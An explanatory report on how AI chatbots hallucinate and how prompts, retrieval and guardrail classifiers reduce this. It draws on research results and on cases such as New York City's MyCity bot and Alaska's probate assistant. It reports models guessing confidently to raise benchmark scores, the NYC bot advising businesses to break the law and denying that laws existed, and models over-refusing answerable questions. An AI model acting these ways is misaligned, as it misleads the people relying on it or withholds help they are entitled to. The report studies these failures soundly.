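Part of the cause lies in the first stage of training, when a model learns to continue text. Spelling and grammar follow patterns that appear everywhere in that text. Birthdays follow none, so the model can reliably give the right one only if the text contained it. But the words "was born on" make some date or other the likeliest continuation in any case. Under simplified conditions, and apart from some correction terms, Kalai and colleagues prove that

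$$\text{hallucination rate}\ \gtrsim\ \text{share of training facts that appear exactly once}$$

If 20% of birthdays appear just once in the pretraining text, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. The share of facts that appear once is an estimate of how much the text leaves out, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. A small bicycle shop's returns policy is like a birthday in this respect, since it follows no pattern and may appear on only one web page.

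Later training could teach the model to say it does not know, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the standard tests discourage this. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average and "I don't know" earns none, so guessing raises the average score. Developers use these scores to choose between versions of a model.

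*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, published in *Nature*, gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5 mini, but it answered almost every question, and more than three-quarters of its answers were wrong. GPT-5 mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

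This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not train a model under different grading to see whether it would guess less. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Why language models hallucinate*, adds that the tests do not directly cause hallucinations. Most of the researchers worked at OpenAI, which can choose its own models by other measures.

### Putting a threshold in the prompt

Kalai and colleagues propose that test questions state the cost of an error. Their sample wording begins "Answer only if you are > t confident", where $t$ is a threshold between 0 and 1. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs $t/(1-t)$ points. An answer with probability $p$ of being right then has an expected score of

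$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. At $t=0.75$, an error costs 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3.) An answer held at 60% confidence has an expected score of $0.6-0.4\times 3=-0.6$, so the model should abstain. At 80% confidence the expected score is 0.2, so it should answer.

An operator could work out a confidence threshold from its own costs. Suppose a correct answer saves the bicycle shop a £4 phone call, and a wrong one costs it £36 in refunds and apologies (invented figures). If $p$ is the model's confidence that its answer is correct, answering is worthwhile when $4p>36(1-p)$, which means $p$ must be above 90%.

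The *Nature* study put such rules into the prompt for four leading models of 2025 and asked them the SimpleQA questions. It also tried a consistency check, in which the model answers twice, compares its two answers, and declines if they disagree. The table shows average scores when an error costs 1 point, so a bot that always declines would score 0:

| Model | Neither | Rule in prompt | Consistency check | Both |
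|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the rule takes only one sentence, and it helped every model. The check, which requires running the model three times, did better than the rule for Gemini and GPT-5 and about as well for the other two.

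The models also declined more often as the stated threshold rose, but not nearly often enough. When the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better to decline every question.

### Payoffs and principles

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tried a fuller prompt in *I-CALM*. They asked the model to state its confidence as a number and told it that a correct answer would score +1, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" +0.4. They also gave it five principles about truthfulness, humility and responsibility, such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence."

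The main test used PopQA, a set of 14,267 factual questions, many about obscure people and works. Each cell shows the share of questions the model answered, with the share of those answers that were wrong in brackets:

| Model | No instruction | Plain request to say "I don't know" | I-CALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 97% (53%) | 29% (22%) | 56% (36%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% (44%) | 70% (33%) | 71% (32%) |
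| Llama 3 8B | 96% (68%) | 0.2% (12%) | 45% (52%) |

With the plain request, Llama answered about one question in 500, which made it useless. Gemini did about equally well with the plain request and the elaborate prompt.

A model could lower its error rate just by declining at random, so Zong and colleagues asked for a best guess after every "I don't know". With I-CALM, GPT-5 mini had withheld 64% of the answers that would have been wrong and 19% of those that would have been right. With the plain request, it had withheld 88% of the wrong answers and 53% of the right ones. Under both prompts, the model declined more often when its answer would have been wrong, but the plain request made it decline much more often overall.

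The plain request scores best under Zong and colleagues' own payoffs, although they regard its caution as excessive. Under those payoffs, a model should answer only when it is more than 70% confident. GPT-5 mini's average payoff works out at −0.05 with no instruction, 0.34 with I-CALM and 0.45 with the plain request. A bot that always declined would get 0.40. If declining earned nothing, I-CALM and the plain request would tie at 0.16, so which prompt is better depends on how bad an unanswered question is for the operator.

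Taking parts out of the prompt showed what each contributed. Without the payoffs, GPT-5 mini answered 76% of questions and got 43% of those wrong. Without the principles, it answered 68% and got 42% of those wrong, so five general sentences about honesty had a measurable effect. Without the request for a confidence figure, it answered only 25%.

### Does the number matter?

GPT-5 mini hardly reacted to the size of the penalty for an error. Zong and colleagues raised it from 1 point to 100. At 100 points, a model maximizing its expected score would answer only when more than 99.4% confident. The share of wrong answers stayed about the same, at 42.5% compared with 41.8%. They also offered 40 points for declining and only 1 for a correct answer. The model declined more often, but it still answered 68% of the questions it would have got right.

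In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each at three stages of training. The prompt contained Kalai and colleagues' rule with a threshold of 0.75. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have increased it.

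The models mostly reacted to being given the option to abstain. When Moon made them answer every question, they got between 35% and 61% right, so a model that declines 91% must be withholding many correct answers. An operator who saw the bot say "I abstain" nine times in ten might think it was following the rule, even though it was ignoring the number.

One possible explanation is that the models couldn't tell how likely they were to be right. Moon tested this by showing each model a candidate answer and stating the probability that it was correct, such as 60%. The models then only had to compare that probability with the threshold. They scored 0.037 on a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold.

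Larger models do better, as the *Nature* results show, but they don't always follow the rule either. According to Moon, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that GPT-4o declined 47% of questions when told to answer if it was at least 10% confident. Each question had four options, so even a blind guess would normally be right a quarter of the time.

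*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models' stated confidence did not change when the announced penalties for wrong answers rose. This is reasonable, since a penalty doesn't change what a model knows. But the models did not decline to answer often enough to offset the penalties, and their scores on hard questions fell well below zero.

An operator could instead ask the model for a confidence figure and have software withhold every answer below a threshold. Zong and colleagues tested this, letting through the same number of answers as I-CALM. GPT-5 mini's error rate was 32%, compared with 36% under I-CALM, but Llama's was 57%, compared with 52%. The confidence figures also need calibration, which means adjusting them so that answers given at 60% confidence are right about 60% of the time. Moon calibrated them on one set of questions and used them on another,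 and the method did worse at a threshold of 0.75 than offering the model "I abstain" as an option, so a shop would have to calibrate on its own customers' questions.

### A small test with older models

A plain instruction sometimes works almost perfectly. In *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, Hintsanen (2026) gave three older OpenAI models 50 questions, most with a short text to answer from. For ten questions, the text contained the answer. For the other 40, the right response was to abstain, because the answer was missing, two sources disagreed, the text was only on a related subject, or the user demanded a confident answer that nothing supported.

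GPT-4o gave an unsupported answer to 15 of the 50 questions with no instruction, and to none when a system prompt told it to abstain if the evidence was insufficient. The same prompt reduced unsupported answers from 19 to none for GPT-4o mini and from 25 to three for GPT-3.5 Turbo. In a further test of 100 questions asked without any text, GPT-4o abstained every time when given the instruction, but GPT-3.5 abstained only 62 times.

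The drawback was that GPT-4o also declined one of the ten answerable questions. With so few questions, the true rate could be close to zero or above 40%. Even with a perfect result on 40 unanswerable questions, the true failure rate could still be about 7%.

The mix of questions also makes the instruction look better than it is, since a bot that always abstained would have got 80% of them right. Suppose 9,000 of the bicycle shop's 10,000 daily questions were answerable. At GPT-4o's rates, the instruction would prevent about 375 unsupported answers a day and cause about 900 false refusals. The figure of 900 is little more than a guess because it is based on a single false refusal, but it shows why an operator should measure false refusals on many answerable questions before using such a prompt.

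Hintsanen's full method adds a program that compares several replies with each other and with the text, and blocks those with too little support. On its own, the program blocked no replies to answerable questions, but it let through 70% of the cases where sources disagreed. GPT-4o had consistently repeated one source, so its replies looked well supported. Combining the program with the instruction lowered GPT-3.5's unsupported answers from three to two and made no difference to GPT-4o in the 50-question test.

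The instruction probably worked so well here because the model could check the supplied text. With the PopQA questions, it had only its own memory to check.

### Detecting ignorance and acting on it

To obey "say you don't know", a model has to detect that it lacks the answer, and that detection has to change its output. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied how the second step fails in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using questions that have no definite answer and passages that lack the information needed.

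From the raw scores for a reply's first token, Nguyen and colleagues took the highest among tokens that begin an ordinary answer and subtracted the highest among tokens that begin an abstention, such as the start of "I don't know":

$$\Delta=z_{\text{answer}}-z_{\text{abstain}}$$

A positive $\Delta$ means the model's best answering token is more probable than its best abstaining one. For one unanswerable question, a small Qwen model had a $\Delta$ of 3.25, which made the answering token about 26 times as probable ($e^{3.25}\approx 26$). The sign of $\Delta$ correctly predicted whether the models would answer or abstain in 97.6% of cases.

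The models usually had a lower $\Delta$ on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones, so they did distinguish between the two. But $\Delta$ was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions. That share ranged from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

A model computes its scores in layers, each adding to the result of the one before. Nguyen and colleagues switched parts of the models off and on and found that a small group, typically about 5% of the parts they examined, largely controls whether a model answers or says it does not know. Parts in the earlier layers push towards answering, and when the question looks unanswerable, parts in later layers counteract them, but often too weakly to stop the model from answering.

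Nguyen and colleagues then trained a small program to read the activity of these parts and decide whether the model should answer. Its decisions were right 12.2 percentage points more often than the models' own, with far fewer false refusals. An operator who rents a model through a plugin can't use this method, because it requires access to the model's internal workings.

Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, examined what a prompt changes inside a model. They gave seven open models 313 solvable maths problems and 1,102 unsolvable versions, made by removing necessary information or adding a contradiction. They trained two simple classifiers on each model's internal activity. One predicted whether the problem was unsolvable, and the other predicted whether the model would say so.

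Both classifiers did better than chance, and they used different patterns of activity. When the prompt hinted that a problem might be unsolvable, the models abstained more often, and it was mainly the "says so" classifier's output that changed. In Gemma 4 31B, a mild hint changed only the "says so" output on 34.6% of the unsolvable problems and only the "is unsolvable" output on 6.6%. Llama 3.1 8B was the exception, with similar rates of 18.9% and 17.6%. The models still rarely refused to answer solvable problems.

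So a prompt can make a model more likely to report a gap it has already detected, but it does little to help the model detect one. However, a classifier may pick up information that the model does not use. Both studies also used questions that nobody could answer from the information given. A false memory of a shop's opening hours may leave no trace for a classifier to find, because the model may represent it much like a true one.

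### How far current models differ

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. One of its measures is a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. It covers only the questions that the model did not answer correctly, and gives the share of those on which it gave a wrong answer when it could have declined:

$$H=\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers}+\text{abstentions}}$$

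In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-6.2 Astra gave a wrong answer, rather than declining, on 59% of the questions it did not answer correctly. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) put this rate at 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. If Astra and Argon each answered 60 of 100 questions correctly (an invented figure), Astra would get about 24 of the other 40 wrong and decline 16, while Argon would get about two wrong and decline 38.

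The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model either got wrong or declined, not among all questions. Based on the SimpleQA scores in the *Nature* study, Gemini 3 Pro got about 28% of all questions wrong and Claude Opus 4.5 about 30%. Their rates would be about 97% and 48%, because Gemini declined almost no questions and Claude declined a third.

The website Live in the Future reported that an earlier model, GPT-5.5, produces about 1.51 confident falsehoods for every correct answer. The site seems to have divided a hallucination rate of 86% by an accuracy of 57%. But the 86% applies only to the 43% of questions the model did not answer correctly, so the correct figure would be about 0.65.

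A low rate can also come from excessive caution, since a bot that declined every question would score 0%. In *KGHaluBench*, Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026) recorded how often 25 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, declined to write a short description of a randomly chosen person, company or artwork. The questions did not invite them to decline. GPT-5 mini declined 49.7% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 4 49.4%, compared with 10.1% for GPT-5, which had the best overall score, and 0.3% for GPT-4.1.

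Robertson and colleagues call the high rates over-abstention, but some of the refusals may have prevented false answers. They did not check this by asking for a best guess after each refusal, as Zong and colleagues did. GPT-5 mini's refusal rate also varied widely with the question. It declined half of these requests but, without any instruction, only 3% of the PopQA questions, and it got more than half of its PopQA answers wrong.

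AbstentionBench, a 2025 benchmark by Kirichenko and colleagues, mainly tests whether models answer questions they ought to decline. According to a summary by Xiros and colleagues, models often invented an answer. Suitable prompts reduced this, but extra training in reasoning made it worse.

### Will better models solve it?

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is not inevitable. A program that answered questions from a fixed list, used a calculator for arithmetic, and said "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate, though it would be of little use as a chatbot. They also expect that even very good models with web search will never reach 100% accuracy, because some questions have no answer that anyone can find. To never hallucinate, a model would therefore have to learn when to decline to answer, however much it knew.

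There are good reasons to expect progress. GPT-4o followed an instruction that GPT-3.5 often broke, and Gemini 4 Argon's 4% shows that a recent model can almost stop guessing on a hard factual test. Greater knowledge also helps, because if a model's accuracy rises from 60% to 80% while its hallucination rate stays the same, it gives half as many wrong answers.

But more capable models don't always guess less. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second on Artificial Analysis's overall index in November and still guessed on most of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first in October, with a higher hallucination rate than its predecessor, Argon. These differences are larger than most of those from rewording a prompt in the experiments above, so an operator may gain more by choosing another model than by rewording "say you don't know".

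Even if the bicycle shop's bot always said so when it didn't know an answer, that would only partly solve the shop's problem. Without the shop's own information, the bot could only say that it doesn't know, and the customer would still have to phone.

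## Answering from official documents: New York City and Alaska

The facts the bicycle shop's bot lacks are on the shop's website. A shop with a few short policies could paste them all into the system prompt, but a city or a court has too many pages for that. Instead, it can search its pages for the passages most relevant to each question and give the model only those. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) compares it to answering with the book open.

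### From web pages to an answer

Before any customer arrives, software collects the shop's pages and splits them into passages, often a few hundred words long. An embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that software can also use to find matching examples.

When a question comes in, the same embedding model turns it into a vector, $q$. The software compares $q$ with the vector of each passage, $d$, usually by the cosine of the angle between them:

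$$\text{similarity}(q,d)=\frac{\sum_i q_i d_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i q_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i d_i^2}}$$

The result is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

Suppose, for simplicity, that each vector has only two numbers, one for how much a text concerns returns and one for how much it concerns crashes. (Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers without such clear meanings.) The question "Can I return a helmet I crashed in?" gets (0.8, 0.6). The shop's general returns passage, at (1.0, 0.1), scores 0.86, and a passage about repairs after a crash, at (0.1, 1.0), scores 0.68. A passage that rules out returns of crashed helmets, at (0.7, 0.7), scores 0.99 and ranks first.

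The software adds the top few passages to the prompt, usually with an instruction to answer only from them, and the model writes its reply. Many systems also search by keyword. GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot, uses several controls besides retrieval.

Each step can spoil the answer. Some passage always comes first, even if it doesn't help. If the shop never wrote down its rule on crashed helmets, or the software missed that page, the general returns passage comes first instead.

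Splitting a document into passages can separate a rule from its exception. Suppose one passage ends with "Helmets can go back within 30 days" and the next begins with "This does not apply once you have worn them outdoors." The second passage mentions neither helmets nor returns, so it may rank too low to reach the model.

The ranking can also put the wrong passage first, because similarity measures whether two texts resemble each other, not whether one answers the other. Magesh and colleagues give the example of a legal research tool that was asked for notable opinions written by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed. The tool returned a real case, Luther v. Locke, which another judge had decided. The search had probably matched the word "judge" and the name of the plaintiff, William Luther.

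Even with the right passage in its context window, the model may misread it or answer from its training instead. Magesh and colleagues warn that a model may apply a general rule that appeared thousands of times in its training data instead of the special rule in the passage. Instructing the model to use only the supplied passages makes this less likely, but that instruction is also a prompt, and the model may not follow it.

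### New York's business chatbot

In October 2023, New York City announced a chatbot for business owners as part of MyCity, its new portal for public services. The bot ran on Microsoft's Azure AI services and promised "trusted information" from more than 2,000 city web pages. (A later audit dates the launch to September.)

Five months later, The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, reported in *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law By This NYC AI Chatbot* that the bot gave unlawful advice. It told landlords they could refuse tenants with housing vouchers, restaurants they could refuse cash, and employers they could take a share of their workers' tips. The Markup found similar errors in other languages.

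Boing Boing (2024) printed the bot's full answer about tips, which begins "Yes, you can take a cut of your worker's tips." The answer then cites the city's page on payroll and tip reporting for the rule that workers who receive $20 or more a month in tips must report them to their employer, who must report them in turn. It gives this rule as the reason an employer may take a portion.

The cited page is about employers and tips, so it would rank high for this question. But it covers who must report tips, not who may keep them. New York State's labour law forbids employers to demand or accept any part of a worker's tips. The model's conclusion does not follow from the two statements about reporting that it used.

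Writing "Yes" before any of the reasons may have contributed to the error, because the easiest way for the model to continue was to justify that answer. If one of the 2,000 pages contained the correct rule, the search missed it before the model made its own error. If none did, the bot should have replied that the page it retrieved covers only the reporting of tips.

A link to a real city page probably made the answer more convincing, though a visitor who opened the link could have seen that the page didn't settle the question. The bot often gave no link.

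In several other errors, the bot denied that a rule existed. It said that no city regulation required businesses to accept cash, although a 2020 law does. It also said that the city had no limits on residential rents and no rules about telling staff of schedule changes. A handful of passages can hardly show that a rule doesn't exist, because the rule may be on a page the search did not return. The safe reply would have been to say that the bot had found no such rule and to suggest asking the city.

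Repeating a question was a poor way to catch these errors. The bot once told a Markup reporter, correctly, that landlords had to accept vouchers, but when ten of the reporter's colleagues asked the same question, it told all ten that landlords did not have to. Quartz also asked and got the correct answer.

### Warnings, refusals and closure

Mayor Eric Adams kept the bot online and promised to fix it, and the city posted a stronger warning not to use its replies as legal or professional advice. But according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence It’s Encouraging Illegal Behavior*, the bot still told a reporter that it was suitable for professional business advice. The city had changed the web page around the bot, but evidently not the text in the model's context window.

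In the same week, Offenhartz (2024) reported in *New York City's AI chatbot has been telling businesses to break the law* that, according to the bot, a restaurant could serve cheese with rat bites if it assessed the damage and informed customers. City pages are unlikely to contain that advice, so the model probably produced it from general patterns in helpful text, where a "yes" with sensible precautions is common.

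The city later improved some answers and seemed to narrow the range of questions the bot would accept, as The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) recounts. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation’s MyCity System* (2025) then found many false refusals. The city's technology office had analysed 48 questions that the bot should have answered, and the bot had not answered 23 of them. (The audit does not explain how the office chose the 48, so this is not an overall refusal rate.)

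The auditors asked twice, in the same words, whether a restaurant could put its trash five feet from the property line. The bot first replied that it had no information, then gave a detailed answer. Identical text produces an identical vector, so the search should have returned the same passages unless the city had changed its documents in between. The difference more likely arose when the model decided whether to answer. Small changes in wording also mattered. A question about summer camps failed with "kid 5 year old" and succeeded with "5 year old kid". This sensitivity to wording could easily put people with limited English at a disadvantage.

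The city and its auditors disagreed about how often the bot was right. The technology office graded the answers itself and claimed more than 95% accuracy, which could still leave nearly one answer in 20 inaccurate. It based that rate on the number of questions it had recorded. When the auditors used the number of questions users had asked, they got a range of 84.8% to 92.7% for August 2025. The auditors' figures may be too low, since they apparently count every unrecorded question as a failure.

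The auditors and the city also disagreed about user feedback. In July and August 2025, people asked the chatbot more than 2,200 questions and rated 70 of its replies, 50 of them negatively. The auditors reported 71% negative feedback and the city about 2.25%. The auditors' figure is consistent with dividing the 50 negative ratings by all 70 ratings, and the city's with dividing them by the number of questions. Neither figure measures accuracy, because few users rated replies and a business owner may not recognise a false rule.

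In January 2026, the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the bot "functionally unusable" and said that cutting it, at a cost of around half a million dollars, was a possible way to save money. The city had taken it down by 4 February. The city never published the bot's instructions or search records, so outsiders can't tell which step caused each error.

### Alaska's probate assistant

Alaska's courts chose a much narrower subject and spent longer on testing. The Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA) answers questions about probate, the court process for distributing a dead person's property. LawDroid, a legal technology company, built it to answer from the court's self-help pages, with an initial grant from the National Center for State Courts.

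*Chatbots for justice* (Runyon, 2025) described AVA as in its final testing phase in February 2025, but AVA did not open to the public until January 2026. A project planned for three months had taken well over fifteen, according to NBC News' *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn’t go smoothly* (2026).

Much of the delay came from false answers. Aubrie Souza, a consultant at the National Center for State Courts, told NBC News that the bot hallucinated "regardless of the model", although it was supposed to use only its collection of documents. When the team asked where to get legal help, the bot suggested the alumni network of Alaska's law school, but the state has no law school.

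That would be reasonable advice in many states, which suggests it came from the model's training data. Perhaps the probate pages contained little about such a broad question. Runyon names two of the models the team tried, ChatGPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both are now old, so a current model might keep to the documents better.

The developers worked to confine AVA to the relevant court documents, though neither account explains exactly how. They also made it cite its sources, which the court found helpful for checking answers. In a simpler fix, the team removed most of AVA's condolences after test users complained that early versions offered too many.

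The court also lowered its goals. Stacey Marz, its administrative director, had hoped the chatbot could give people the same help that staff give in person. She told NBC News that the team was "not confident that the bots can work in that fashion", because some answers were inaccurate or incomplete. A person who submits the wrong probate form because of a chatbot could lose time or money.

To test AVA, the team wrote 91 probate questions, compared each answer with the court's approved content, and had LawDroid correct the problems. Checking every answer by hand took too long, so after several rounds they cut the list to 15 questions, according to Court Leader's Advantage (2026), a podcast for court managers (NBC News reports 16). The shorter list included basic questions, complicated ones, and some that AVA had previously got wrong.

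A list of 15 questions can miss a serious error rate. A bot that answers 5% of questions wrongly has about a 46% chance ($0.95^{15}$) of getting 15 randomly chosen questions all right, but less than a 1% chance of getting 91 all right. The short list includes known problems, which makes it harder than a random one. But LawDroid had already adjusted the bot to answer those questions, so success on them is weaker evidence that it will answer untried questions correctly.

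Since the launch, the court has offered AVA on its website for probate questions only. The Alaska Court System's *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* warn that it may make mistakes and cannot give legal advice. Each answer links to the pages it relied on, which users should check. The court keeps transcripts and may invite outside organisations to audit the answers, but it does not appear to have published an error rate. The FAQs also state that AVA provides no information from other sources, but the trouble in development suggests that this describes how AVA is designed to work and is not a guarantee.

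Other developers report better results. The makers of Beagle+, a legal chatbot in British Columbia, told Runyon that repeated testing had brought it to 99% accuracy in legal conversations, though Runyon doesn't explain how they measured this.

### How much retrieval helps

Magesh and colleagues ran the best-known independent test of commercial retrieval systems in the spring of 2024. Sellers of legal research tools had advertised retrieval as a cure for hallucination, and LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". The researchers asked three of these tools 202 legal questions and published their test plan in advance, so they could not choose questions after seeing the answers.

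They counted a reply as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. Refusals and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete. The approximate results were:

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

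All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without any documents, so retrieval probably helped, although the tools also differed from GPT-4 in other ways. Practical Law's hallucination rate was about as low as Lexis's only because it left so many questions without a complete answer. Nearly half of its remaining replies contained a hallucination, compared with about a fifth for Lexis.

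Since the tools display the documents they retrieve, the researchers could often trace an error to its likely cause. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinations in Lexis but only 20% of those in Westlaw, where 61% involved faulty reasoning about the text. Better search would therefore have helped Lexis more. Westlaw often retrieved a relevant case but reported the opposite of the court's decision, or attributed a party's argument to the judges. Its replies were also the longest, averaging 350 words, which left more chances for error.

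Magesh and colleagues included overruled cases, conflicts between courts and false premises because lawyers need research most when the law is unclear. These rates therefore don't describe the tools' everyday performance, even in 2024. LexisNexis released a new version soon after the test, and the underlying models have improved greatly since. The study is still good evidence that retrieval alone doesn't end hallucination.

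### Passages that do not contain the answer

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examines how models behave when the search fails. It calls a set of passages sufficient for a question if there is some plausible answer to the question given the information in the passages. A passage can be highly relevant without being sufficient. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a question about which laboratory had the room 404 that gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage about what causes the error matches the question closely but doesn't name a laboratory. New York's page on reporting tips was insufficient in the same way.

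A system's overall error rate depends on how often the passages are sufficient, $S$, and on what the model does in each case:

$$P(\text{wrong})=P(S)\,P(\text{wrong}\mid S)+P(\text{not }S)\,P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{not }S)$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that the bicycle shop's search finds sufficient passages for 85% of questions, and the bot gets 4% of those wrong and half of the others. It would then get 10.9% of all questions wrong (3.4% plus 7.5%). A perfect search would reduce that to 4%. With the existing search, a bot that declined whenever the passages were insufficient would get only 3.4% wrong, but it would leave 15% of questions unanswered.

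Joren and colleagues found that models from 2024 often gave a wrong answer when they should have declined because the passages they were given were insufficient to answer the question. A Gemini model judged whether the passages were sufficient, and it agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 test cases. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma, a small open model, answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no passages and 66.1% with insufficient ones. The questions with insufficient passages may have been harder, which would explain some of the rise.

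Adding passages generally made models decline fewer questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without passages and 52% with them, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. GPT-4o's rate hardly changed, from 34.4% to 31.2%. Some of the decrease is desirable because the passages often contained the answer. Gemini must also have been able to answer some questions from memory, so something in the test's prompt probably discouraged answering without documents.

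Models also made errors when the passages contained enough information to answer the question. They sometimes failed to combine facts from different passages or to do the necessary arithmetic. When they did not answer such questions correctly, they usually gave a false answer instead of declining.

Joren and colleagues advise against declining every time the passages are insufficient, because the leading models still answered 35–62% of those questions correctly, from memory or by a lucky guess. They combined the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence to decide which answers to withhold. This raised the share of correct answers among those given by 2–10% for some models and datasets, but made no difference for others. But their questions were mostly about public facts. Declining is the better default for operators such as shops and courts, because a model's memory is much less useful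 for one shop's returns policy, and a court can't easily check a correct answer that none of its pages supports.

Newer systems can search again before declining to answer. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a Google product that checks whether the passages it found are sufficient, lists what is missing, and searches for it. It correctly answered 90.1% of 824 difficult questions, most of which required facts from several documents. Google doesn't report how many of the remaining 82 or so questions the system declined to answer. Google ran the test itself and used a language model to judge the answers. Customers' questions are usually simpler, so a shop's chatbot might do better than 90%.

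### Grounded but false

A grounded answer makes only claims that the supplied passages support, so it can still be false if the passages are wrong. Joren and colleagues explicitly define sufficient context to include passages that give a wrong answer.

Suppose the bicycle shop shortens its returns period from 60 days to 30 but leaves an old page online. If the search returns that page, the bot will tell customers that they have 60 days. This answer is false but grounded in the page, so a program that compared the two would find no error. If the model ignored the page and happened to say 30, the answer would be true but ungrounded.

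This problem is common in law because old decisions stay in the database after a higher court has rejected them. Lexis+ AI answered a question about abortion law with a standard that the US Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022. It linked to a real case, still valid in itself, that described the old standard. Magesh and colleagues count this as a hallucination, although the reply matched the text it cited.

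New York's bot may have had the same problem. In April 2024, *New York City's AI Chatbot Keeps Getting Facts Wrong* (Shibu, 2024) reported that the bot gave the city's minimum wage as $15 an hour, the previous year's figure, instead of $16. It also missed a rule on credit card surcharges that had taken effect that February. An outdated page would explain both errors, but so would the model's training, since most of the training text dated from before the changes.

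The city could have found the source of the error by checking the passages the model received. If they gave the wage as $15, the proper fix was to correct the web page, not to change the prompt or the model. If they gave it as $16, the page was right and the model had made the error.

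## Separate checks on questions and answers: Singapore and DoorDash

With retrieval alone, the model that writes an answer also decides whether the question is in scope and whether the passages support what it writes. A guardrail is a separate program that makes one of these decisions.

### Singapore's off-topic classifier

An operator needs examples of off-topic questions to train a program that recognises them, but it has none before launch. Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech) used GPT-4o to generate them, as described in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (Chua, Chan and Khoo, 2024). It produced more than two million pairs, each with a system prompt for an imaginary chatbot and a user question. Half the questions were on topic and half were off topic. For example, a healthcare policy bot might get a request for a Python program.

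They used about 17,000 pairs to train and tune two small classifiers, which estimate the probability that a question is off topic for a given system prompt. Because the system prompt is part of the input, the same classifier can serve many bots. One, a bi-encoder, turns the prompt and the question into vectors separately and compares them. The other, a cross-encoder, reads both as a single text.

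The table shows results on 17,201 other invented pairs. Precision is the share of stopped questions that were off topic, and recall is the share of off-topic questions that the method stopped.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Trained cross-encoder | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Trained bi-encoder | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4o mini, asked only to label the question | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4o, told in its prompt to refuse | 0.94 | 0.97 |
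| GPT-4o mini, told in its prompt to refuse | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Closest match among six examples | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| Similarity of question and system prompt | 0.97 | 0.42 |

Prompting GPT-4o worked nearly as well as the trained classifiers. GPT-4o mini did better when it only had to label a question than when it also had to answer it, so separating the two jobs seems to help even if the same model does both. (The published F1 score for GPT-4o mini's refusals doesn't match its precision and recall, but the gap remains whichever figure is wrong.)

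The classifiers are also fast, each taking about 0.03 seconds per question on a modest graphics card. GovTech has used the off-topic check internally since September 2024 and offers it to public officers through a service called Sentinel.

### Invented questions and real ones

GPT-4o wrote both the training questions and the test questions, so the scores of 0.99 partly reflect how well the classifiers learned patterns in GPT-4o's writing. When Llama 3.1 405B wrote the test questions instead, recall fell to 0.94 for the cross-encoder and 0.90 for the bi-encoder.

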